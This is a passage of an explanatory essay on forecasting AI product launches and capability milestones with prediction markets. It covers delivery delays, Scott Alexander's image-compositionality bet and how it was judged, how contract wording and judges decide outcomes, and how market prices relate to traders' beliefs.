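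Apple's Siri had the longest delay. Apple promised a more capable assistant in June 2024 and presented it again two years later, on 8 June 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features*). A week later, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) reported Mike Rockwell's explanation of why Apple's work had taken longer than expected. This time Apple promised the assistant for the fall. By late July, Christoffel had used a test version for a month (2026, *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*), and Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September (AppleInsider, 2026, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*).

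The wait was 826 days from the first announcement but 98 from the second. A trader pricing a Siri contract in June 2026 would have badly overestimated the remaining wait by using the first delay as a guide. By then Apple was about to release a test version to people outside the company, and it releases a new version of its phone software every September.

A revised date can still slip, though. On 31 March 2025, Altman announced an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download. According to ActuIA, he promised it within the year, then delayed a June launch because of "an unexpected and remarkable technical breakthrough". On 12 July, in the week it was due, he postponed it again to allow for more safety tests. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, the date on its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That was several weeks after the July date, but almost five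 months before the end of the year, the deadline he first gave.

### Sora and the contracts on it

OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024 without a launch date. In March its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told The Wall Street Journal that Sora was coming "definitely this year" and perhaps in "a few months", according to 9to5Google (2024). Covering the same interview, Fortune (2024) reported that Sora still cost too much to run and that the risk of misinformation in an election year would affect the launch plans.

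Polymarket traders could bet on three deadlines for Sora's public release. Accrue's *Sora*, a list of markets, shows that the contracts for a release before May and in June paid NO, while the contract for 2024 paid YES. The June and 2024 contracts had the same rules apart from the date. According to the rules reproduced on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, an open beta or an open waiting list counted as a release, but a closed beta did not. The 2024 contract attracted 368 traders, while Struct lists 50 for the June contract.

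Kalshi traders were betting on the same event. CoinDesk's *Kamala Harris Pulls Well Ahead of Trump on Polymarket* (2024) reported on 12 August that they gave Sora a 38% chance of launching before 2025, down from 75% when the contract opened in May. If the contract opened in mid-May and traders had assumed a constant hazard rate, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the chance to about 57%. The further drop to 38% implies that they cut their estimate of the monthly rate from about 0.18 to 0.10.

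Traders cut the price too far between May and August, at least in hindsight. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, 22 days before the deadline, so the May price earned a Brier score of 0.06 and the August price 0.38. One contract can't show that the August traders reasoned badly. They had seen six months pass without a launch, and CoinDesk had offered a reason for the delay, citing an estimate that serving the creators on TikTok and YouTube would take 720,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of $21.6 billion.

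OpenAI launched a smaller product than the one it had previewed in February, so it did not need to serve all those creators. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), subscribers to the ordinary Plus plan could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. Clips could last up to 20 seconds, compared with up to a minute in the February preview. The company used a faster version of the model and did not launch in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. The contract still paid YES. Traders who asked when OpenAI could offer the February product to everyone were forecasting something harder than the rules required.

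A company can often meet a deadline by releasing a reduced version of its product, so a loosely worded milestone is more likely to be met than the technical obstacles alone would suggest. Releasing less doesn't help if the criteria specify length, quality or worldwide access. If a milestone requires a ten-minute video, for example, a 20-second one doesn't count.

### Why the dates slip

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a habit that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in the 1970s. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even assuming everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

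People underestimate how long a plan will take when they imagine its steps and don't ask how similar plans turned out. They rarely imagine the step that causes the delay. Content refusals and server capacity delayed GPT-4o's voice mode, and the work of combining several systems delayed GPT-5. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the base rate, the record of comparable projects, and adjusting from there.

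Companies also have reasons to announce products early even when they expect a delay. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that an early announcement can persuade customers to wait for a new product instead of buying a rival's. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao argued in *Truth or Consequences* (2001) that some software firms deliberately announced products too early in order to discourage competitors from entering the market.

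The timing of several announcements fits this account. OpenAI showed Sora on the day Google announced Gemini 1.5, and GPT-4o a day before Google's developer conference. It presented o3 on the last of twelve days of holiday product announcements. This timing doesn't prove that OpenAI expected the delays, since rival AI companies will often have news in the same week.

How far a trader can trust a new date depends on which explanation is right. If the company is sincerely too optimistic, its estimates should improve as fewer steps remain to go wrong. If it is trying to keep customers from leaving, a new date may mean little until outsiders can use the product. Siri's second date came with a test version and held, while the open-weight model's June and July dates came with nothing outsiders could try, and both slipped.

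### What executives predicted

In March 2025, Amodei predicted, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code", which put the deadline at September 2025. The forum user jessicata, who quotes the forecast in her yearly collection of AI predictions on LessWrong, judged it "False in the relevant sense".

Whether Amodei was right depends on what "the code" means. jessicata rejected a count of all lines written worldwide, since a simple script can produce any number of them. She preferred to count code that large technology companies had accepted into their products, and expected AI's share of it to be below 90%. One commenter thought the number of lines was a natural reading, but noted that Amodei had been talking about jobs, which suggested he meant economically useful code. The commenter still thought Amodei was probably wrong on that reading. Another commenter linked to an analysis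 finding that the claim was false even at Anthropic.

The people in the discussion mostly agreed about the result, even though they disagreed about how to measure it. A market could not have relied on that agreement. It would have needed a defined body of code, a way to tell who had written each part, and a source that would publish the figure.

Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata called this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. A model can beat every person at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Because Musk said "probably", his forecast could have been reasonable even if it turned out to be wrong.

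Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon is about 12 hours, though uncertain, and by that measure the prediction came true several months early. But a model is expected to fail half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and the horizon measures how long people need for a task, not how long the model keeps working.

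Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata judged, one was correct and one partly correct. Eight of the other nine overestimated AI, and the last, her own, underestimated it. She warned that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. Her tally is therefore a reason to discount bold public claims, but it is much weaker evidence about the average forecaster.

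### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues, provides a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. The latest batch had the lowest share of full hits, two out of ten, along with five partial hits.

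The authors found that most of their misses were wrong about timing more than direction. For example, in 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2024 and now describe it as "overtaken by events". In an analysis of predictions up to 2024 that gave half credit for partial hits, the authors scored 75% on products and company behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment.

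The authors grade themselves, but they publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree. A few of the hits listed in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* look generous:

| Prediction | Published reason for calling it a hit |
|---|---|
| Small hybrid models match the best ImageNet accuracy, 90.88% | A model reached 89.53% |
| An AI-generated song enters the Billboard top 10 or Spotify's top hits of 2024 | An earlier song "already did this", and another reached number 27 in Germany |
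| A large AI company acquires or builds an inference chip company | Altman was reportedly raising money, and cloud companies were building their own chips |

Counting all three as partial hits would lower the strict rate to 43% and the half-credit rate to 55%. This would hardly change the overall result, but it would have mattered a great deal to a trader with money on one of those questions.

The 48% hit rate depends on how bold the forecasters are as well as how much they know, so it does not measure the chance that an announced AI product arrives within a year. The forecasters choose what to predict, and they say they prefer specific, unlikely events to safe ones. Someone who picks events with a true chance of 50% should get about half of them right, while someone who picks near-certainties should get nearly all of them right. The forecasters attach no probabilities, so nobody can calculate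 their calibration or a Brier score. Many of the predictions also have nothing to do with a company's promise, such as those about the market value of the chip-equipment maker ASML and whether a generative video game would top the charts on Twitch.

### Releases without notice

All eleven products in the table had a waiting period because the selection rule required one. GPT-4o's text and image features had none, since OpenAI began releasing them the day it announced them. A version had apparently been in public use for weeks under another name. Willison (2024), in *Hello GPT-4o*, identified it as the "gpt2-chatbot" that visitors had been trying on Chat Arena, a site where people compare models.

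Launches of this kind are common. Segreto's counts add up to 59 flagship models from seven laboratories between January 2024 and June 2026, far more than the announcements in the table. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that Polymarket users were betting in December 2025 on whether OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and that GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. Delivery lags don't help answer such a question, because there may be no announcement to count from.

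Surprise releases matter most when any company can satisfy a contract's criteria. If an announced product has a 64% chance of arriving in time, and there is an independent 20% chance that another company meets the criteria without warning, the probability of YES is 1 − (0.36 × 0.80), or 71%. If the contract names the announced product, the probability is still 64%.

### The same question with different reference classes

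A trader can get almost any estimate from the eleven announcements, depending on which ones they consider similar. The adjusted column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count so that a few cases can't produce a probability of 0% or 100%.

| Reference class | Delivered within six months | Raw share | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
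| All eleven | 7 of 11 | 64% | 62% |
| Shown before release | 3 of 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Not shown before release | 4 of 5 | 80% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 7 of 8 | 88% | 80% |
| Other companies | 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% |
| No date at the announcement | 0 of 2 | 0% | 25% |

A product that OpenAI has shown without giving a date belongs to several of these classes, whose adjusted shares run from 25% to 80%. Two traders who both consult the record could therefore differ by 55 points if they choose different classes. The gap between OpenAI and the other companies is probably exaggerated, since Siri, Grok 3 and Mythos are in the table partly because their delays or restrictions became famous. A trader could reasonably start near the overall figure and move part of the way towards the figure for the class that fits best.

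The time since a product's announcement also matters. By August 2024, Sora had gone six months without a release, so the 64% no longer applied to it. Only products still unreleased after six months were comparable. Apart from Sora and Mythos Preview, which was announced less than a year ago, these are Grok 3, which arrived within a year, and Siri, which did not. Traders could not have used either case at the time.

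If their video company had posted its clips about six months before the deadline, Erik and Farah could use the 50% figure for products that a company had already shown. Using it instead of Erik's 70% and Farah's 90% would lower Erik's overall estimate from 34% to 24% and Farah's from 55% to 30%. Most of the remaining six-point gap would come from their different views of the judge.

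## How wording and judges decide whether a milestone counts

Erik and Farah agreed that the video company had an 80% chance of building its model in time, but Erik gave the judge a 75% chance of accepting the evidence and Farah 95%. Both left out the possibility that the judge would say YES to a model that couldn't really do the job. A fuller estimate includes it:

P(YES) = P(capable) × P(YES given capable) + P(not capable) × P(YES given not capable).

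Suppose Gita and Hugo both think there is an 80% chance that the technology is "capable", meaning that it does what they have in mind, whatever the judge decides. Gita expects a lenient judge, who would say YES 95% of the time if the technology is capable and 30% of the time if it isn't. Her estimate of the chance of a YES is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 82%. Hugo expects a strict judge, who would say YES 50% of the time if the technology is capable and never if it isn't, so his estimate is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%.

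The formula also shows how far technical news should move a price. Each extra percentage point on P(capable) raises the price by only the difference between the two judge probabilities, which is 0.65 points for Gita and 0.5 for Hugo. If a leak convinced both of them that the technology worked, Gita's estimate would rise to 95% and Hugo's to 50%. Their estimates would then be further apart than before, even though they agreed about the technology.

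### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years AI would master compositionality in images, which means putting the parts of a description together correctly. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Vitor thought a real fix would require something like an internal model of the world, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to be enough.

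Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the two men would give the best available image generator five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
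- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one was right in every detail. Alexander needed three successes. If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory after judging that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts, those with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because, he reasoned, asking for a robot had made the prompt harder.

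Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to grade AI output, showed the images to ten of its graders. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, partly because some thought the bell was a globe. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. According to the wiki entry *Edwin Chen*, Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly succeeded, and Alexander withdrew his claim and added it to his public list of mistakes.

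Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, graded newer models in January 2024 and reported that none of Midjourney's 50 images passed (Chen, 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*). DALL·E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer right in two, but it never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

The astronaut prompt would have been the third success, and DALL·E 3 came close. Chen asked people who hadn't seen the prompt to describe two disputed images. One described the first as a fox in red lipstick floating in front of an astronaut. In the second, they saw an astronaut holding a fox, but took the supposed lipstick for a cherry or a tongue. Alexander was one success short because the astronaut wasn't holding the fox in the first image and the lipstick wasn't recognizable in the second.

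In December 2024, a forum user gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander was the stricter judge this time and allowed it only three. That was still enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run to its deadline. On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he could call the basketball red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

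| Images from | Model | Graded by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Forum user | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

Google announced Imagen in May 2022, so by Alexander's first count AI had reached the milestone before he made the bet, but by Surge AI's count it still had not done so 20 months later. For a six-month question on the same five prompts, the choice of grader would have mattered more than anything the laboratories did in that time. Alexander later wrote that the stricter judges seemed right in retrospect, because the earlier models got some pictures right by coincidence.

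### Two forecasts of one verdict

Forecasters could also bet on whether any model would win by the end of 2023, with Chen as the judge. His January 2024 verdict resolved the question as NO. Alexander reports that a prediction market had given him a 62% chance, while Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows 90%.

The 62% was the price on Manifold, a play-money market, while traders were waiting for Chen's verdict. Zvi Mowshowitz, a trader and newsletter writer, recorded it in *2023 Prediction Evaluations*. DALL·E 3 was already on sale, and anybody could run the prompts. Mowshowitz made two images for each prompt. One prompt clearly succeeded, one could go either way, one failed but might succeed with more attempts, and two looked hopeless. Traders were therefore mostly forecasting how Chen would grade pictures that already existed.

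The 90% is the combined forecast of 85 Metaculus users. Metaculus doesn't date the figure, but it stopped accepting forecasts on 31 December 2023, eight days before Chen published his verdict. A Metaculus forecast stays in the combined figure until its author changes it, so some of the 85 forecasts may have been based on the technology as it stood months earlier. On Manifold, anyone who thought the price was out of date could profit by correcting it. Both forecasts favored the wrong outcome, with Brier scores of 0.38 for Manifold and 0.81 for Metaculus.

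Mowshowitz had bought NO at about 71% in February 2023, mainly because of how Chen judged images rather than what image generators could do. He had noticed in Surge AI's 2022 grading that Chen seemed to ask whether a stranger could work out the prompt from the picture, which is a harder test than whether the picture fits the prompt. "Always know your judge," he wrote. Chen was optimistic about the technology and expected Alexander to win by 2025, so a trader who looked only at Chen's opinion of AI would have guessed wrong.

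### What the winner had shown

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, accepted that Alexander had won. But he argued in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the result didn't show that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a company can always train a model on extra examples of a known failure. Marcus tried a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered Alexander a new bet.

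Alexander argued that "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns, and that AI had repeatedly done things critics thought required it. He also published his own example of a failure, in which GPT-4o couldn't draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and expected models to overcome the problem once they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

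Marcus's tests make it unlikely that GPT-4o had merely learned the five prompts. It correctly drew a scene that wasn't in the bet but was as complicated as anything in it: a nightclub with a scientist carrying a red basketball on a blue frisbee. It failed mostly on longer descriptions or unusual numbers of body parts. The two men agreed that GPT-4o was much better than DALL·E 2, and they agreed about who had won. They disagreed about whether the remaining errors were a matter of degree, and the bet had no rule for deciding that.

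Soon after agreeing to the terms, Vitor had also objected, in a comment under a 2022 essay by Marcus, that counting the best of ten images made the task too easy. If a model gets each image right 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With the same odds on all five prompts, it would pass three or more, and so win, 77% of the time. GPT-4o didn't need the extra attempts, but a trader forecasting the date of the first win should have taken them into account.

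Vitor still thought the bet was useful because it made both sides state a vague intuition as a claim that could turn out to be false.

### Who decides

Each way of judging a question gives traders something different to predict.

| Who decides | What traders have to predict | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question's creator | One person's reading of their own question | The creator changes the rules or loses interest |
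| A named expert | The expert's standards | The expert is stricter than expected, or can't be reached |
| An exchange's staff | The literal wording and a named source | The source measures something else |
| A vote of token holders | What voters expect other voters to say | A borderline case has no obvious answer |

Market creators can leave themselves very little discretion. In Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023), the creator promised to prompt Midjourney for a building with a neon sign reading "Pizza" and to resolve YES if at least 10 of 20 images spelled the word correctly. In March 2023, 1 of 20 did, and the market eventually resolved NO.

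Even this test had a loophole, because the creator could run it early, up to once a day, and a single success would settle the market. Traders were therefore partly betting on how often the creator would run it. A model that spelled the word correctly 40% of the time would have only a 24% chance of passing any one test, but a 94% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Other creators change the rules after people have traded. The creator of a Manifold market on the number of parameters in an OpenAI model first said they would consider cancelling it only at the end of 2025. In July 2025 they announced that they might cancel it earlier if no reliable figure appeared. The change may have been sensible, but it slightly altered the terms of the bet for traders who had already bought shares.

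A named expert's verdict is easier to predict if their past verdicts are public, as Chen's were. But the market then depends on one person being available. Alexander failed to reach Chen in late 2024, which would have been a serious problem if money had depended on an answer that month.

Polymarket's token holders profit by voting with the majority, which works when they can all look up the same fact. They couldn't look up whether a llama has a bell on its tail. Surge AI's graders, who had no financial reason to guess one another's answers, split evenly on that question. Token holders voting on it would have to guess which reading other voters would find more natural, and traders would have to predict how the vote would turn out.

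### Contracts on the "best" model

Exchanges avoid arguments about quality by naming a source to decide the outcome. Most contracts on which company has the best AI model use the leaderboard of LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena. According to Contrary Research, visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model.

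In April 2026, Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, a partner site's copy of a Kalshi market, showed Claude at 51%, Gemini at 26% and ChatGPT at 15%. Someone who expected OpenAI to have the most capable model at the end of the year could still have thought 15% was fair, because visitors vote on answers they can judge in a minute or two, and a model that is better at week-long research might gain few votes for it.

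The leaderboard also has a setting called style control, which adjusts for the fact that people tend to prefer long and neatly formatted answers. Contracts with nearly the same name can use different settings:

| Contract | Style control | If models tie |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, end of 2026 | Off | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Polymarket, end of June 2026 | Off | Company name that comes first in the alphabet |
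| Polymarket, end of December 2025 | On | Company name that comes first in the alphabet |

Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* reproduces the rules for the June contract, and its *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces the rules for the December contract. Polymarket checks the leaderboard at noon Eastern time, so a model that takes first place that afternoon is too late to count.

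A trader can check whether such differences justify different prices by estimating how often one contract would pay when the other wouldn't. The difference between two contracts' probabilities is P(only the first pays) − P(only the second pays), so it can't be larger than the chance that they resolve differently. If a trader thinks there is a 15% chance that the leader with style control on differs from the leader with it off, a price gap of up to 15 points could be reasonable.

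Kalshi and Polymarket use different rules, but the rules nearly always produce the same winner. Kalshi starts with a rank that treats models as tied unless one is statistically clearly better. No model can be clearly better than the one with the highest score, so that model always ranks first or ties for first, and it then wins the first tie-break. Polymarket simply takes the highest score. For the same date and hour, the two exchanges could name different winners only if the top scores were exactly equal. If the gap between two leading companies were equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10, they would tie about 5% of the time, which is too rare to explain a ten-point difference in price between the exchanges.

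The forecasts of 62% and 90% on Alexander's bet both depended on Chen's verdict for the same year, so the wording explains almost none of the 28-point gap.

A contract can also depend on whether its data source stays available. According to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, the contract resolves NO if the leaderboard permanently disappears. Even a trader certain that a model would reach the score should therefore have paid slightly less than a dollar for YES.

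### Questions left open and questions without an answer

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024. Metaculus users had been forecasting the date since April. But *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) was still open on Metaculus in June 2025, with a median forecast of 16 July 2025 and a 25.5% chance of release after 30 December. By August the displayed estimate had moved beyond 30 December, and Metaculus still hadn't resolved the question in October.

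The administrators may have overlooked the launch, or thought that a release to paying subscribers in some countries wasn't public enough. Either way, anyone who had correctly forecast December 2024 was still waiting for a score ten months later, and a careless reader could have taken the displayed date as evidence that Sora was late. The question had only 21 forecasters. Metaculus resolved *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), which 1,200 people had answered, on the day of the announcement.

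A company can also remove the thing that forecasters are predicting. A survey that closed in January 2025 asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its models as a "High" risk for persuasion by the end of the year. The median answer was 40%. In April, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside its system of risk ratings. No model could now receive the rating, however persuasive it was. The question ended as N/A, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

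The survey also asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which OpenAI had started rating differently. In May 2025 the organisers announced in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* that this question and the one about persuasion would both resolve AMBIGUOUS. But Epoch AI's published final results count the CBRN question as YES, with the comment that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original description of a High risk. Metaculus had copies of both questions. In July 2026, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* still showed a 15% chance and *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* a 10% chance, with no resolution for either.

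A forecaster who gave the second question a 30% chance of YES would get a Brier score of 0.49 under the final verdict and no score under the one announced in May. The final verdict was probably closer to what the forecasters had meant. But deciding which questions to save and which to void also affects how accurate the forecasters look, especially if the saved questions tend to resolve YES.

Even after every question is resolved, it can be unclear who won. After Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, the organisers found an ambiguity in their scoring rules, so Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* gave a second list of winners.

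### Strict rules or the intended meaning

Another question in that contest was whether AI would generate videos at least ten seconds long from a prompt. The videos didn't have to be good. Mowshowitz found everything available in 2023 "highly disappointing and rather useless", but he had bet on YES because he knew such videos would count, and he won. Someone who wanted to know whether AI video would be useful by the end of the year learned almost nothing from that result. Mowshowitz noted that many of his large losses on Manifold came from misreading a question or missing something obvious.

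Strict wording can also exclude evidence that most people would accept. One question in the AI survey was about the best score on the original seven tasks of RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. The score used to resolve it covered only five of those tasks. A judge who applied the wording literally would have rejected that score and probably had no other to use.

The organisers were stricter about SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In their May update, they refused to count a 71.7% score for OpenAI's o3 because it came from the best of five attempts. They argued that software engineers can't normally see the hidden tests that would show which attempt was right. Alexander's bet allowed ten attempts, which suits someone who wants one good picture and can pick it out at a glance. The right number of attempts depends on how people would use the capability, so the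 question has to specify that number.

Strict rules seem better for a benchmark score or a launch date, with a backup source and a stated procedure in case the test changes. These rules may not capture what the question was meant to measure, but traders can see in advance how they fall short. Strict rules don't work for judgments such as whether movement is realistic or a film is convincing, because any rule precise enough to remove the judge's discretion will also accept some bad videos and reject some good ones. Those questions benefit more from a fixed number of attempts and several graders who don't know which traders would profit from each answer.

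Keeping the test prompts secret until the deadline would deal with Marcus's worry about training data, but traders wouldn't know how hard the test was unless the writer published similar prompts as examples. The judge could grade some existing videos in the same way before trading opened, including a few borderline ones. If Gita and Hugo had both seen those grades, they would have had much less reason to disagree about how strict the judge was.

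## Why a market price differs from what traders believe

Traders who agree about the rules and the judge can still hold very different beliefs, and a market combines those beliefs into one price. If YES trades at 26 cents, the traders' average estimate of the chance could be much higher or lower than 26%, because the price also depends on how much each person bets, what else they could do with the money and why they are trading.

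### From one price to many beliefs

Charles Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005) models traders who care only about expected profit. Each has a fixed budget, unrelated to their beliefs, and none is rich enough to move the price alone. They spend their whole budget on YES if they think the chance of the event is above the price, and on NO if they think it is below, however small the difference.

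Suppose 100 of these traders have $100 each and YES costs 26 cents. If 26 of them think the chance is above 26%, they spend $2,600 and get 10,000 YES contracts. The other 74 spend $7,400 on NO at 74 cents and also get 10,000 contracts. Each YES contract must be matched with a NO contract, so the market balances. If 30 traders wanted YES instead, demand for YES would exceed demand for NO and the price would rise. In this model, the share of traders who think the chance is above the price always equals the price. At 26 cents, nearly three quarters of the traders therefore think the chance is below 26%.

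The average belief could still lie anywhere in a wide range. If the 26 optimists put the chance just above 26% and the other 74 think the event is impossible, the average is about 7%. If the optimists are certain of YES and the others put the chance just below 26%, the average is about 45%. For any price *p*, the average belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest at 50 cents, from 25% to 75%. At 5 cents, it is about 0.3% to 10%.

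Those limits require extreme opinions. If the 26 optimists said 35% and the others said 20%, the average would be 24%, close to the price. If optimists had more money than pessimists, the traders who thought the price too low would hold 26% of the money rather than make up 26% of the people. Manski also showed that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards it, as long as nobody changes sides.

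### Why the average is often close to the price

Few people would bet all their money because they thought a 26-cent contract was worth 27 cents. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) drops the assumption that traders would do this and assumes logarithmic utility instead, which means that a trader values each doubling of their wealth equally. At price *p*, a trader with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *q* then buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) YES contracts, where a negative number means selling.

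At a price of 26 cents, a trader with $100 who believes the probability is 27% buys about 5 contracts for $1.35, and one who believes it is 36% buys 52 for $13.51. Manski's trader would buy 385 in either case. Because the size of the bet is proportional to the gap between belief and price, buying and selling balance exactly when the price equals the average belief. If some traders are richer than others, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

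So Manski's wide range comes from assuming that traders are indifferent to risk and bet everything, while the exact match comes from assuming a particular dislike of risk. The two assumptions can lead to different prices even in a simple dispute. Suppose 100 equally wealthy traders all put a milestone at either 20% or 60%:

| Traders at 20% | Traders at 60% | Average belief, and price with logarithmic utility | Price if everyone bets everything |
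|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 24% | 20 cents |
| 70 | 30 | 32% | 30 cents |
| 50 | 50 | 40% | 50 cents |
| 30 | 70 | 48% | 60 cents |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several other attitudes to risk. When beliefs covered a range of ten percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average belief. The gap between the two grew as beliefs spread out and was largest when traders didn't mind risk. Traders who disliked risk less than the logarithmic rule implies pulled prices towards 50 cents, and those who disliked it more pushed prices towards zero or a dollar.

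They also compared market prices with people's stated opinions. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's victory cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of people thought he was the more likely winner. The average beliefs consistent with both figures ranged from 54% to 59%, depending on the assumptions. In a contest where about 1,320 players per game estimated American football teams' chances of winning, market prices were also close to the average or median estimate.

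That evidence is reassuring for elections and football, but opinions about an AI milestone may be more spread out. If traders are split between 20% and 60%, their estimates have a standard deviation of up to 20 percentage points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied a survey about stock prices in which the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, and found that the price their model predicted depended heavily on the attitude to risk they assumed.

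Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected that nobody needs the price to be an average of traders' beliefs. Supporters argue that prices predict well, and Manski had not offered a better way to combine people's information. That is a good defence of prices as forecasts. If accurate traders grow richer, an average weighted by wealth may beat a simple one. But the price is a poor guide to how much traders disagree. With logarithmic utility, YES costs 40 cents whether everyone believes the probability is 40%, or half believe it is 20% and half believe it is 60%.

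### Money tied up until the deadline

Suppose a milestone has a 3% chance of arriving within six months, so a NO contract has a 97% chance of paying a dollar. A trader could instead leave the money in an account that pays 4% a year, or about 2% over the six months. The trader should therefore pay at most 95.1 cents for NO, because that amount would grow to 97 cents in the account, which equals the contract's expected payout. YES can stay at 4.9 cents even if well-informed traders all think the chance is 3%, because betting against it would earn them no more than the account would.

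Buyers of YES give up interest too, so a trader who believes 3% should pay at most 2.9 cents for it. Between 2.9 and 4.9 cents, that trader has no reason to buy either side. This gap is two cents wide at every probability, but it is centred on the trader's estimate only at 50%, where it runs from 49 to 51 cents. At 97%, it runs from 95.1 to 97.1 cents. Tying up money can therefore leave unlikely events priced too high and likely ones priced too low.

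The effect is larger when the market has more time left. YES could stay at 6.7 cents with a year to go, but at only 3.3 cents with one month to go. The effect also grows if traders have better uses for their money. Someone who expects to make 10% on other bets over the six months would pay at most 88 cents for NO, which leaves YES at 12 cents.

An exchange can remove most of this cost by paying interest on positions. Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward on the value of positions in certain markets, and can change the rate. If the reward matches what the trader in this example could earn elsewhere, the trader should be willing to pay up to 97 cents for NO. However, blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* lists only markets about elections and national leaders, not AI. Kalshi began paying interest on both cash and open positions in 2024. On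 Manifold, traders could instead use their mana in another market, where a skilled trader may expect to earn much more than 4% a year.

### Fees, small markets and other motives

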